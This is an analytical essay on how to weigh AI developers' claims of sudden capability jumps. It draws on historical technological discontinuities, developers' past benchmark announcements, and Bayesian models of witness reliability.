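AI has only a few years of usable data, so it helps to look for jumps in older technologies. The largest collection is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by the research group AI Impacts, which last updated it substantially in 2020. The group looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, found historical data on a related measure, and calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new data point was. In its example, a technology that improves by 2 units a year stands at 600, then reaches 800 five years later. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

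AI Impacts studied 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, including 39 equal to at least a hundred years. Many of these came from trends too irregular to predict. Only 14 were both larger than a hundred years and clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Those 14 came from ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. On average, such jumps made up 1.4% of the new data points in a trend.

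AI Impacts picked trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and includes a guess that about 4 of the 50 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. Even this figure may be too high, according to the same page, because AI Impacts began with technologies that someone had already suggested as candidates.

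The size of these jumps also depends on the assumed trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes were growing exponentially, it was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the warships used for comparison had been growing at an accelerating rate, closer to a hyperbola, and on that curve it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

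These figures are hard to turn into a prior for AI models. The smallest jump that AI Impacts counted was ten years of progress, whereas a developer may be claiming six months. The group found no ten-year jump in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, nor from AlexNet, the 2012 program often credited with a breakthrough in image recognition, but either could have included a jump of a year or two that was too small to be counted. The 1.4% figure is best used as a check on extreme claims. Even in trends chosen for their jumps, only about one new data point in 70 was an enormous jump, so the prior for an enormous jump in AI should probably be no higher than that.

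The type of measure seems to matter too. Of the 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of ships, 11 had a jump of more than a hundred years. None of the six trends that tracked something closer to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, had a jump that large. Six trends are too few to be sure of the pattern, but it is a reason to expect fewer jumps in a broad index of capability than in a narrow test.

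### Jumps on a single benchmark

Results on narrow tests can jump even when the underlying technology improves smoothly. Grace's account of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how. Aeroplanes had been getting steadily faster since 1903, but they could not set the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly far enough. The record speed then roughly quadrupled.

A benchmark can have the same kind of threshold if a task requires several skills and a model gets no credit until it has all of them. The S-shaped curve behind the ECI produces a similar effect without a threshold. Suppose a model's capability rises by one unit a year, starting four units below the difficulty of a benchmark whose steepness is 1. Its yearly scores would be 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. The score rises 3 points in the first year and 23 in the fifth, even though capability grows by the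 same amount in both. Claude Fable 5.2's leap on the robot test RoboDojo could partly reflect this effect.

### Why large jumps are commoner than a normal curve implies

The record contains one or two gaps as large as 4.4 points in 17 steps. A fitted curve would give a more precise prior than this count, but it would make such gaps look much rarer than they have been. With the reasoning models' standard deviation of 1.2 points, a normal curve, the symmetrical bell shape that describes many kinds of random error, puts the chance of a gap that large at about 1 in 13,000. The Student-t distribution, a similar curve with thicker tails that allows for the small number of models, puts it at roughly 1 in 700.

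The scatter is so small partly because Epoch began a new line at the largest jump, which removed that jump from the scatter. The scatter measures ordinary variation between models that developers build in broadly the same way. New methods can also cause surprises, and months of ordinary releases provide very little evidence about how often new methods will appear. Ho and colleagues also tested whether the errors in their own data followed a normal curve. One test found no evidence against it, but three others rejected it.

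Epoch's prediction interval does better because it also accounts for uncertainty about the scores and the trend line. In late April 2026, the interval's upper limit was about four months ahead of trend. Epoch's method gives about a 5% chance of a larger gap, which is close to the result of the simple count. The agreement is encouraging, but the interval doesn't explicitly include the chance that the next model will begin a new trend line.

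### Forecasters have often expected too little

Past forecasts suggest that AI capabilities have exceeded expectations more often than they have fallen short. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood in September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's progress. The shortfall is large on the current ECI, where growth of 6 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have put the best model in August 2025 at about 137, but GPT-5 scored 150. More recently, Ajeya Cotra, an experienced forecaster, predicted time horizons for 2026 and within two months considered her forecast much too low.

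These mistakes don't mean that every trend line is too low. A line through only the six record models from o1-mini to GPT-5 also rises about 14 points a year. Extended ten months, it predicts a score of 162.0 for June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. None of the seven record models in that period was more than 1.5 points above the line. (This uses Epoch's current scores for all the models, so a forecaster in August 2025 would have had slightly different numbers.)

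On the ECI, the trend line's predictions were much too low around the arrival of reasoning models and very accurate afterwards. A claim that a model is "far beyond what experts expected" should have a higher prior than a claim that it is far above a fitted line, because expert expectations can lag behind a trend that has already steepened. The next surprise could also be downwards. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

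### A prior for each size of claim

These ranges are rough judgements based on the evidence above. They give the probability that a new record model is at least this far ahead of the current ECI trend, before its developer has said anything about it.

| Months ahead of trend | ECI points | Prior | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 10–20% | two of 17 record steps |
| 4 | 4.7 | 4–10% | one step in 17, and Epoch's interval |
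| 6 | 7 | 1–5% | no step this large in points, but o1-preview was 9 months ahead at the old rate |
| 12 | 14 | 0.2–2% | no clear case on the ECI, and the rarity of huge jumps in other technologies |

The last two rows rely most on judgement. None of the 17 steps was a twelve-month jump, but that rules out only a rate above about 16%, so the much lower range comes mainly from how quickly large gaps become rare in other trends. The wide ranges still matter less than the difference between rows. If a developer would announce 90% of real jumps, a claim is more likely true than false when the false-alarm rate is below 4.7% for a 5% prior, or below 0.9% for a 1% prior.

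The table applies to one model chosen in advance. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the median time a leading model now stays on top at about seven weeks. With seven new leaders a year and a 4–10% chance for each, the probability of at least one four-month jump in a year is between 25% and 52%. Someone who follows AI news should expect a real jump of this size at least every few years, while still doubting that any particular release is one.

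Evidence about how a developer built the model can justify a prior outside these ranges. The prior should be higher if outsiders already know that the model uses a new training method or far more computation than its predecessors, and lower if it is a routine update. The developer's own account of a breakthrough shouldn't affect the prior, because it is part of the claim that the prior will be used to assess.

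## What a developer's past accuracy shows

A developer's past announcements of leaps give some evidence of how often its claims are false alarms. Outsiders have carefully checked only a few such announcements, most of them from OpenAI. The claims fell short in different ways, and only one was plainly false. How a claim fell short matters as much as how often this happened, because an accurate score for a model nobody can buy calls for a different correction than a false claim does.

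### Two tests of o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3 and said it had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, where most rivals scored around 2%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the version OpenAI released the following April and got about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

OpenAI's original claim was narrower than the headline figure suggests. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, as saying that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computation on each answer. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI adds that the announcement contained two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. The lower score turned out to be about right.

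We still don't know what produced the higher score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computation, or an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the 290 in Epoch's test. Epoch took no part in OpenAI's runs, so it can't tell which explanation is right. OpenAI had also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which Fortune (2025) treated as a reason to scrutinise the company's results very closely. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, so both scores are also less reliable than they looked.

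The smaller o3-mini had a similar gap. OpenAI reported 32%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, while Epoch got 11%. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get the higher performance out of the model.

OpenAI's other big result for o3 came from an outside tester, the nonprofit ARC Prize. It runs ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. At OpenAI's invitation, it tested a preview of o3 before the announcement. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's usual spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize called this a "step-function increase" in what AI could do.

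Four months later, ARC Prize tested the model that customers could use. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one. At the high setting, the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept that result off its leaderboard because the tasks a model finishes first tend to be the easier ones. If we count the missing answers as wrong, the score is about 30%.

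OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, tuned for chat and given less computation. It also said that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but that it hadn't trained the released model directly on the puzzles. So the December scores, which an independent tester had measured, were correct but a poor guide to what customers would get in April. They were better evidence of what OpenAI could achieve when cost hardly mattered, which may be what forecasters most want to know.

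### Ten Erdős problems

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions were already in published papers, which GPT-5 had found. Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation".

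The claim became less accurate as people passed it on. According to Scientific American, it began when a mathematician named Sawhney asked ChatGPT to look for earlier work on one problem and got a reference to a solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven. Sellke wrote that the ten problems were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. That was true, but Bloom had started the list in 2023 for his own use (Quanta Magazine, 2026), and a problem could stay open on it simply because he didn't know of a solution. Weil instead called the problems "previously unsolved", which was false.

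An accurate claim by a researcher can become inaccurate when an executive repeats it, even if nobody lies, so a developer's technical documents may deserve more trust than its staff's social media posts. Weil's post named specific problems in a field that Bloom, an expert, was following, and Bloom corrected it quickly. Outsiders might never have discovered a similar exaggeration about a private test.

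A false claim about a capability doesn't show that the capability is far off. Since Weil's mistake, AI tools have helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly by searching the literature. The mathematician Terence Tao soon reported that AI had solved one of them, problem 728, more or less on its own, and that nobody had found the result in earlier work.

Tao also warns that these problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. Many of the easier ones have had little serious study, so a problem can stay open for fifty years without much effort to solve it. Weil had written that all ten problems had been open for decades. Even if GPT-5 had solved them, that description could have made the feat sound greater than it was.

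OpenAI handled its next big claim of this kind differently. In May 2026, it announced that a model had overturned a belief mathematicians had held for nearly 80 years, and it published supporting remarks from several mathematicians, including Bloom (*OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem*, 2026).

### Kinds of gap

A claim may be false, it may be true of a different version or setting, or the gain may be real but smaller than announced. The developer may also report a result correctly but be mistaken about its cause.

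| Announcement | Who checked it | Result | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 scores 75.7% and 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 (December 2024) | ARC Prize | correct for the preview, but 41% and 53% for the released model | different version and setting |
| o3 passes 25% on FrontierMath (December 2024) | Epoch AI | about 10% for the released model | different version or setting |
| o3-mini scores 32% on FrontierMath (early 2025) | Epoch AI | 11% | probably a different setting |
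| GPT-5 solves ten unsolved Erdős problems (October 2025) | Thomas Bloom | earlier papers already contained the solutions | false |
| A model overturns an 80-year-old belief in mathematics (May 2026) | Bloom and other mathematicians | they supported the result | none found |

All five announcements are OpenAI's, but the problem of different versions isn't limited to OpenAI. *Nobody's Perfect* reports that, around the time of o3's release, Meta admitted promoting benchmark scores for a version of a model that developers could not use.

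In this small set, a difference in version or setting is the most common gap and the easiest to anticipate. Readers can ask whether the tested model is the one on sale, how much computation it used, and which questions it answered. If the announcement leaves out any of this, they should expect the product to score lower.

### How claims shrank inside Anthropic

Employees can also make mistaken claims of a leap internally, when they aren't trying to impress the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the capabilities and safety report published with Claude Mythos Preview, describes several such claims. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller or "differently shaped" than staff had first thought.

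In some cases, the model had seemed to discover something by itself but had carried out an approach that a person had specified. The result was as claimed, but the model didn't deserve the credit for it. In other cases, the credit became harder to assign once Anthropic had pieced together the full timeline.

Anthropic notes that it investigated only positive claims, which creates a selection effect. Some of the contributions would then be likely to turn out smaller than they first looked, even if the staff's first impressions were right on average. Suppose each impression equals a contribution's true size plus a random error, and that true sizes vary as much as the errors do. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the best estimate is halfway between the impression and the average, so a contribution that looks four units above average is probably about two units above it. Anyone who investigates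 only the most impressive reports will therefore find that most of them overstated the contribution.

Public announcements are selected in a similar way. A developer that tests many models on many benchmarks will tend to announce a leap when its results are unusually good, and such results are partly due to luck. Later checks will therefore usually give lower results, even if every measurement was honest. Someone who believes a claimed jump should still expect it to be somewhat smaller than announced.

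Anthropic's account isn't purely an admission against interest, although it makes the company's own model look less impressive, which may make it more credible. Under its safety policy, Anthropic had to decide whether AI was dramatically speeding up its research, for example by doubling the pace of progress. It used the shrinking claims as one of four reasons to conclude that this hadn't happened. A company with a stake in that conclusion could have been too quick to shrink the claims, though the finding is still informative.

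The same document contains a second sign that first impressions of a model tend to be too favorable. Anthropic asked 18 employees whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One said it already could, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on its harness. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so this time.

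### Laplace's rule

To use a track record in a calculation, we have to turn a count of past claims into a probability. The simplest method is Laplace's rule, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace:

probability that the next claim is correct = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

The rule assumes that each claim has the same unknown chance p of being correct, and that we consider every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely before seeing any claims. After s correct claims out of n, the probability of each value of p is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s). The average value of p is then (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which keeps a short record from producing certainty. A developer that has been right five times out of five gets an estimated 6/7, or 86%, chance of being right the next time, rather than 100%.

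In a hypothetical example, a developer has been correct in 19 of 20 routine claims, such as ordinary benchmark scores, and in 3 of 5 claims of sudden capability gains.

| Record | Laplace's rule | 90% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 routine claims | 20/22 = 91% | 79% to 98% |
| 3 of 5 jump claims | 4/7 = 57% | 27% to 85% |

Someone who knew only the developer's record on routine claims would believe its next claim of a sudden jump far too readily. But five jump claims are so few that the accuracy rate estimated from them could easily be 30 percentage points too high or too low.

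The 57% estimates how often an announced jump turns out to be real, so it already reflects how rare jumps are. If we multiplied it by a low prior, we would count that rarity twice. To use Bayes' rule, we need the false-alarm rate, and to calculate that we must also count the occasions when the developer had no jump and announced none.

Suppose the five jump claims came from 45 releases. Three releases were real jumps, and the developer announced all three. It also wrongly announced two of the other 42 as jumps. Laplace's rule then gives a false-alarm rate of 3/44, or about 7%. If the developer would announce 90% of real jumps, the likelihood ratio is about 13. A claimed two-month jump with a prior of 15% then has a 70% probability of being real, while a claimed twelve-month jump with a prior of 1% has only a 12% probability.

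These calculations assume that the developer is as likely to announce a false twelve-month jump as a false two-month one. But false twelve-month jumps are probably rarer, because they require a bigger mistake. A developer's record on small claims is therefore weak evidence about a much larger claim.

### Which past claims to count

Every claim belongs to several groups. Weil's post was a claim by OpenAI, a claim about mathematics, and a claim by an executive on social media. Each group has its own rate of error, and probability theory doesn't determine which to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Narrowing the group removes cases that are unlike the claim we want to judge, but may leave us with only two or three.

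A developer's accuracy on routine claims may differ from its accuracy on claims of a sudden jump. A routine score usually comes from a standard procedure that the developer has run many times. A jump claim also depends on which past trend the developer compares the score with, and it often involves a new model, an unusual setting or a private test. The developer may also gain more from exaggerating a jump. The routine record still has some value, because a developer that can't report ordinary scores correctly will probably not do better with extraordinary ones.

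How far to combine the two records is a matter of judgement. In the invented example, treating all 25 claims as equally relevant gives 23/27, or 85%, while using the jump claims alone gives 57%. A compromise is to count each routine claim as a tenth of a jump claim, which adds 1.9 successes and 0.1 failures to the jump record and gives 66%. The data don't show that a tenth is the right weight, but choosing a weight forces the hearer to say how similar the two kinds of claim are.

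The estimate also depends on what counts as correct. If we score OpenAI's five checked announcements by their literal wording, four stand or at least have not been refuted, and Laplace's rule gives 71%. If a claim is correct only when the result also held for the model that customers received, or when a published proof held up, only the May 2026 result passes, and the rule gives 29%. Both standards are reasonable, but a customer should care more about the lower figure, and someone asking whether OpenAI invents results should care more about the higher one. Neither figure is precise, especially since the two FrontierMath gaps probably share a cause and so aren't really separate trials.

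The choice of which claims to check distorts the record further. Suppose a developer makes 100 claims, of which 90 are correct. Critics check half of the wrong claims, because those look suspicious, but only a tenth of the correct ones. That means they check five wrong claims and nine correct ones, so the developer appears to be 64% accurate when it is 90% accurate. A developer can also bias the record in its own favour by inviting outside testers only when it is confident of the result. Both problems may affect the five announcements. Bloom responded to a claim that looked wrong to him, whereas OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test o3 and chose which mathematicians' remarks to publish in 2026.

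Developers sometimes change their announcements before anyone can check them. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared versions of the launch post for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI first listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on one test, then changed the score to 78% less than three hours later and to 83% the next day. OpenAI said adjustments between a draft and the final version were normal, but some of these came after publication. Anyone tracking a developer's accuracy therefore needs dated copies of its claims.

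Finally, Laplace's rule gives old and new claims the same weight, although developers can change. Seven months after Weil's unchecked post, OpenAI announced a result with mathematicians' comments attached. That is a reason to weight its recent claims more heavily than its older ones, but one well-handled announcement hardly proves a lasting change.

### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

A developer's forecasts need a separate record from its reported results. The developer has seen the scores it reports but not the outcomes it forecasts, though it may know more than outsiders about its unreleased models. A failed forecast may show poor judgement about the future without showing that the developer misreports what it has measured.

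In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an autumn 2025 analysis from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tries to make this prediction checkable. Redwood interprets it as implying that AI could do virtually all of the work of AI research without human help, and most of the scientific and office work that people can do remotely. Redwood would call the prediction clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously couldn't do any of these things.

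It is less clear how confident Anthropic was. In a blog post, the company wrote that "we expect" powerful AI by then, but in its formal submission it wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The post cited an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which he had written that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Like the strongest-sounding claim about the Erdős problems, the post went further than its source. Redwood assumes Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, while Redwood's own estimate was 6%.

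If the forecast fails, that alone should not count heavily against Anthropic. Suppose the company is either well calibrated, so that half of the events it calls 50% likely happen, or overconfident, so that only 6% of them do. A failure has a probability of 50% in the first case and 94% in the second, so it would less than double the odds that Anthropic is overconfident. A success would be more informative, multiplying the odds that the company is well calibrated by about eight. With so few forecasts this bold, neither outcome would settle whether Anthropic is well calibrated.

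In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood thinks this didn't come true on time, though it considers the case complicated. It also thinks the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of progress. By autumn 2025, Claude was probably writing most of the code Anthropic's staff added to the company's software, yet employees reported that it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

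Redwood could find no other milestones published by Anthropic, so it constructed some by compressing *AI 2027*, a published scenario of very rapid progress, to fit Anthropic's date. On that timeline, by September 2026 AI would usually complete engineering tasks that take a person many months, and by December it would fully automate research engineering. These milestones are Redwood's guess at what Anthropic's forecast implied, and Anthropic never endorsed them.

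In late 2026, the forecast is still unresolved, but progress looks well behind the reconstructed timeline. Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed most internal research tasks lasting four to eight hours. Those agents are another company's, but they are very far from completing tasks that last many months.

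Redwood's own expectations may have been too low, however. It extrapolated METR's trend to a time horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, but early in the year METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though that estimate was very uncertain. Redwood also expected AI to make engineers at AI companies about 1.75 times as productive by December. In April, Anthropic reported that its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second rests on employees' impressions. Anthropic estimated that such a gain would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two.

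Redwood said in advance that if progress in 2026 fell between its own expectations and the timeline it had built for Anthropic, it would expect powerful AI sooner than before, and that Anthropic should probably expect it later.

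## When an unprecedented claim lowers trust in the developer

Our initial trust in a developer depends on its track record, but its next announcement can change that trust. If a company with a good record says that its new model is a year ahead of trend, we should usually give more credence to such a jump and also trust the company somewhat less. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to adjust each belief.

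### Careful and careless developers

Hearers rarely know a developer's false-alarm rate, so they have to consider several possible rates at once. In the simplest case there are two. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a developer is careful, which here means that it would announce a jump at only 0.5% of releases without one. There is a 10% chance that it is careless and would do so at 20% of them. Either kind would announce 90% of real jumps, and 2% of releases are real jumps. With these invented numbers, 100,000 releases would produce the following announcements:

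| | From careful developers | From careless developers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real jumps announced | 1,620 | 180 | 1,800 |
| False jumps announced | 441 | 1,960 | 2,401 |
| All announcements | 2,061 | 2,140 | 4,201 |

Of the 4,201 announcements, 1,800 are about real jumps, so hearing one should raise our belief in the jump from 2% to 43%. Only 2,061 of the announcements come from careful developers, so hearing one should also lower our confidence that this developer is careful from 90% to 49%.

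The same announcement can make a jump more believable and the developer less so. Before the announcement, by far the most likely situation was that there was no jump and the developer wouldn't claim one. The announcement rules this out and leaves only real jumps and false alarms. Both are now much more likely than before, and because careless developers cause most of the false alarms, the developer is also more likely to be careless.

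Suppose an outside tester then gets a result that is ten times more likely if the jump is real than if it isn't. Belief in the jump rises to 88%, and trust in the developer recovers to 82%, although the tester learned nothing about how the developer works. Even conclusive proof of the jump would only return trust to 90%, because careless developers announce real jumps as often as careful ones. Proof that there was no jump would reduce trust to 18%.

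The loss of trust depends on how unlikely the claim was beforehand:

| Prior probability of the jump | Belief after the announcement | Trust after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 87% | 80% |
| 5% | 66% | 66% |
| 2% | 43% | 49% |
| 0.5% | 16% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 21% |

People may therefore disagree about whether a developer is trustworthy because they disagree about how rare jumps are. Someone with a prior of 10% for a jump would still have 76% trust in this developer after its claim, while someone with a prior of 2% would have 49%. If the true rate is 10%, the second person trusts the developer less because of their own mistake about the rate. Hume's Indian prince would likewise have thought less of honest travellers who described ice.

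Readers can also easily count the loss of trust twice. The 43% belief in the jump already accounts for the possibility that the developer is careless. If readers used the reduced trust of 49% to reassess the same announcement, they would wrongly lower their belief in the jump to 15%.

### Henry's celebrity stories

In *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, the philosopher Lydia McGrew analyses the case of Henry, a character Robert Fogelin, another philosopher, invented to defend Hume. Henry tells friends at dinner about chance meetings with Woody Allen, Desmond Tutu, Osama bin Laden and many others. Any one of these stories might be true, but as the list grows, his friends stop believing any of them. Fogelin thinks this happens simply because the whole list is so improbable. He concludes that a sufficiently improbable report, even of a single event, should make us doubt the witness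 instead of believing the report.

McGrew disagrees and uses simple numbers to show why. She gives a prior of 1% to each meeting and to Henry being an extravagant liar. Henry has an 80% chance of telling the story of a meeting if it happened or if he is a liar, and otherwise never tells it.

| Stories told | Chance that the first story is true | Chance that Henry is a liar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
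| One | just over 50% | just over 50% |
| Two | about 2% | about 99% |
| Three | just over 1% | about 99.99% |

The first story makes the meeting fifty times more likely, even though it also raises the suspicion that Henry is a liar. The later stories destroy his credibility because that suspicion carries over from one story to the next, while each new meeting starts from its own 1% prior. A tendency to lie would explain every story, but if Henry is honest, each one requires a new coincidence. McGrew compares this to winning lotteries. Someone who wins three separate 100-ticket lotteries is more likely to have cheated than someone who wins one million-ticket lottery, although the odds against winning honestly are the same.

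Developers that announce a jump with every release have a similar problem. In the careful-or-careless example, a second unchecked jump claim, about a different model, would leave each claim with only a 15% chance of being true and reduce trust in the developer to 9%.

But a developer's claims are usually less independent than Henry's stories. Henry's meetings were coincidences, whereas a developer that had found a much better training method could produce several models in a row well above the old trend, so one discovery would explain all the claims. Outsiders also check some claims before the developer makes the next one, and a confirmed jump restores the trust lost when it was announced. A series of claimed jumps therefore lowers trust most when nobody has confirmed the earlier ones and the developer offers no plausible common cause.

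A low prior doesn't always reduce trust. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, makes an exception for outcomes that are improbable only because they are specific, such as the winning number in a fair lottery. Adding a second newspaper to Price's example shows why. Suppose one newspaper prints the right number 99% of the time and the other only 80%, and both spread their mistakes evenly over a million tickets. Each has exactly a one-in-a-million chance of printing 482,916 tomorrow, so seeing that number in print doesn't help a reader tell which newspaper is more reliable.

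Likewise, the exact figure in a benchmark score doesn't lower trust in the developer, but a claim that the score is far above trend can. Careless developers make that claim falsely more often than careful ones do.

### Reliable sources and randomisers

A simple model by two other philosophers gives a general rule for when trust falls. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, assume that a source is either fully reliable or no better than a randomiser, and that we don't know which. A reliable source reports a thing if and only if it is so. A randomiser makes the report with a fixed probability a, whatever the facts are. If h is the prior probability of the claim and r is the prior probability that the source is reliable, then in the simplest version of the model:

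trust after the claim = hr ÷ [hr + a(1 − r)]

belief after the claim = h[r + a(1 − r)] ÷ [hr + a(1 − r)]

Trust therefore falls exactly when h is smaller than a, that is, when the claim is less likely to be true than an unreliable source is to make it. If h is 2%, r is 90% and a is 20%, trust falls to 47%. If a is only 1%, trust rises to 95%, although the claim is just as surprising. So a surprising claim can raise trust in its source if unreliable sources rarely make claims of that kind.

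The model is crude, since real developers are neither infallible nor random, but it also bears on long announcements. Bovens and Hartmann show that a second favourable result from the same source, on a different test of the same hypothesis, can make the hypothesis less likely. This happens when the source was doubtful to begin with, an unreliable source would nearly always report success, and the tests are weak.

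For example, suppose a source has a 30% chance of being reliable, and if it is unreliable, it reports success 99% of the time whatever the results. Each test has a 30% chance of success if the hypothesis is true and no chance if it is false. If the hypothesis starts at 50% probability, the first reported success raises it to 53%, but the second lowers it to 51%. Two successes in a row were unlikely even if the hypothesis was true, so they mainly suggest that the source reports success regardless of the results. A developer that many people already doubt may therefore gain little by publishing more charts of successful results.

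Agreement between independent sources has the opposite effect, which McGrew (2025) describes as giving back credibility that a witness had lost. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) point out in *Testimony* that several independent witnesses may inspire more confidence with an implausible report than with a more plausible one. They call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning.

To see why, suppose everyone in a police line-up is equally likely to be guilty. Each witness has a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable witness picks someone at random.

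| People in the line-up | One witness names a person | Two independent witnesses name the same person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 90% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 99% |

With 100 suspects, any particular one is less likely beforehand to be guilty, but two witnesses who are guessing will almost never pick the same one. Agreement between testers of an AI model is likewise most informative when the finding is specific. If two testers who haven't spoken to each other report that a model solved the same obscure problem by the same unusual route, they probably didn't agree by chance. Agreement only that a model is above trend is weaker evidence, because two careless testers could easily both report that.

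People without training in probability seem to reason in roughly this way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, ran two experiments with 100 people each. In the first, participants on average put the chance of a stock market crash within six months at 32% and the reliability of economists at 60%. After an economist predicted a crash, they considered a crash more likely and the economist less reliable. After two more economists agreed, they raised their rating of the first economist's reliability, although that economist had said nothing new.

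The researchers then told participants that all three economists had attended the same school. Belief in the crash and trust in the economists both fell, and they fell further if the school had a bad reputation. In the second experiment, the researchers didn't say whether the school was good or bad, but trust still fell. The results match the Bovens and Hartmann model in the direction of the changes, but not in their exact size. They are also a reason to be careful about counting a developer's employees as separate witnesses, because colleagues have much more in common than a school.

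### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Suppose a thermometer in a London garden reads 45°C in January. We might reject the reading because London is never that hot in January, or because we notice that the thermometer hangs above a heating vent. The first reason is what the philosopher John Pollock called a rebutting defeater, a reason to think that the conclusion is false. The second reason is an undercutting defeater, a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion.

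For a jump claim, the rebutting defeater is that jumps of this size are too rare, which is reflected in a low prior. The undercutting defeater is that the developer earned its good record on claims unlike this one, so the record gives little reason to expect a low false-alarm rate here. This brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. If the claim is completely undercut, belief in the jump stays at 2%, where it was before the announcement, because a worthless report isn't evidence against the jump.

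Different evidence answers each objection. Any strong evidence of the jump can overcome a low prior, whoever produces it. To answer the undercutting objection, the developer has to show that its method would have given a different result if there had been no jump. For example, it could publish the test or run it on older models whose abilities outsiders already know.

The rebutting objection is strongest when outsiders have a long, steady trend on the same measure. It is quite strong against a claimed twelve-month jump on the ECI, because such a jump has no clear precedent. It is weak for a new benchmark, because nobody knows how much its scores normally vary.

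A claim deserves less trust if it rests on a new benchmark that belongs to the developer. Outsiders can't check the benchmark's trend, and the developer may have picked it from several candidates after seeing the results. Suppose each of 20 private measures has a 1% chance of showing a jump by accident. If the measures are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. A developer that reports only a measure that jumped therefore has a false-alarm rate of 18%, even if it ran every test honestly.

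The false-alarm rate is also likely to be higher when the developer expects no outside check, because exaggerating is then less risky and the developer has less reason to look for its own mistakes.

A strong motive to claim a jump weakens the claim as evidence only if it increases false claims proportionally more than true ones, since developers also have a motive to announce real jumps. Suppose a company normally announces 80% of its real jumps and falsely announces a jump at 1% of other releases, for a likelihood ratio of 80. Just before a share sale, it might announce every real jump but also make false announcements at 10% of other releases. The ratio would then fall to 10, because true announcements could rise by at most a quarter while false ones rose tenfold.

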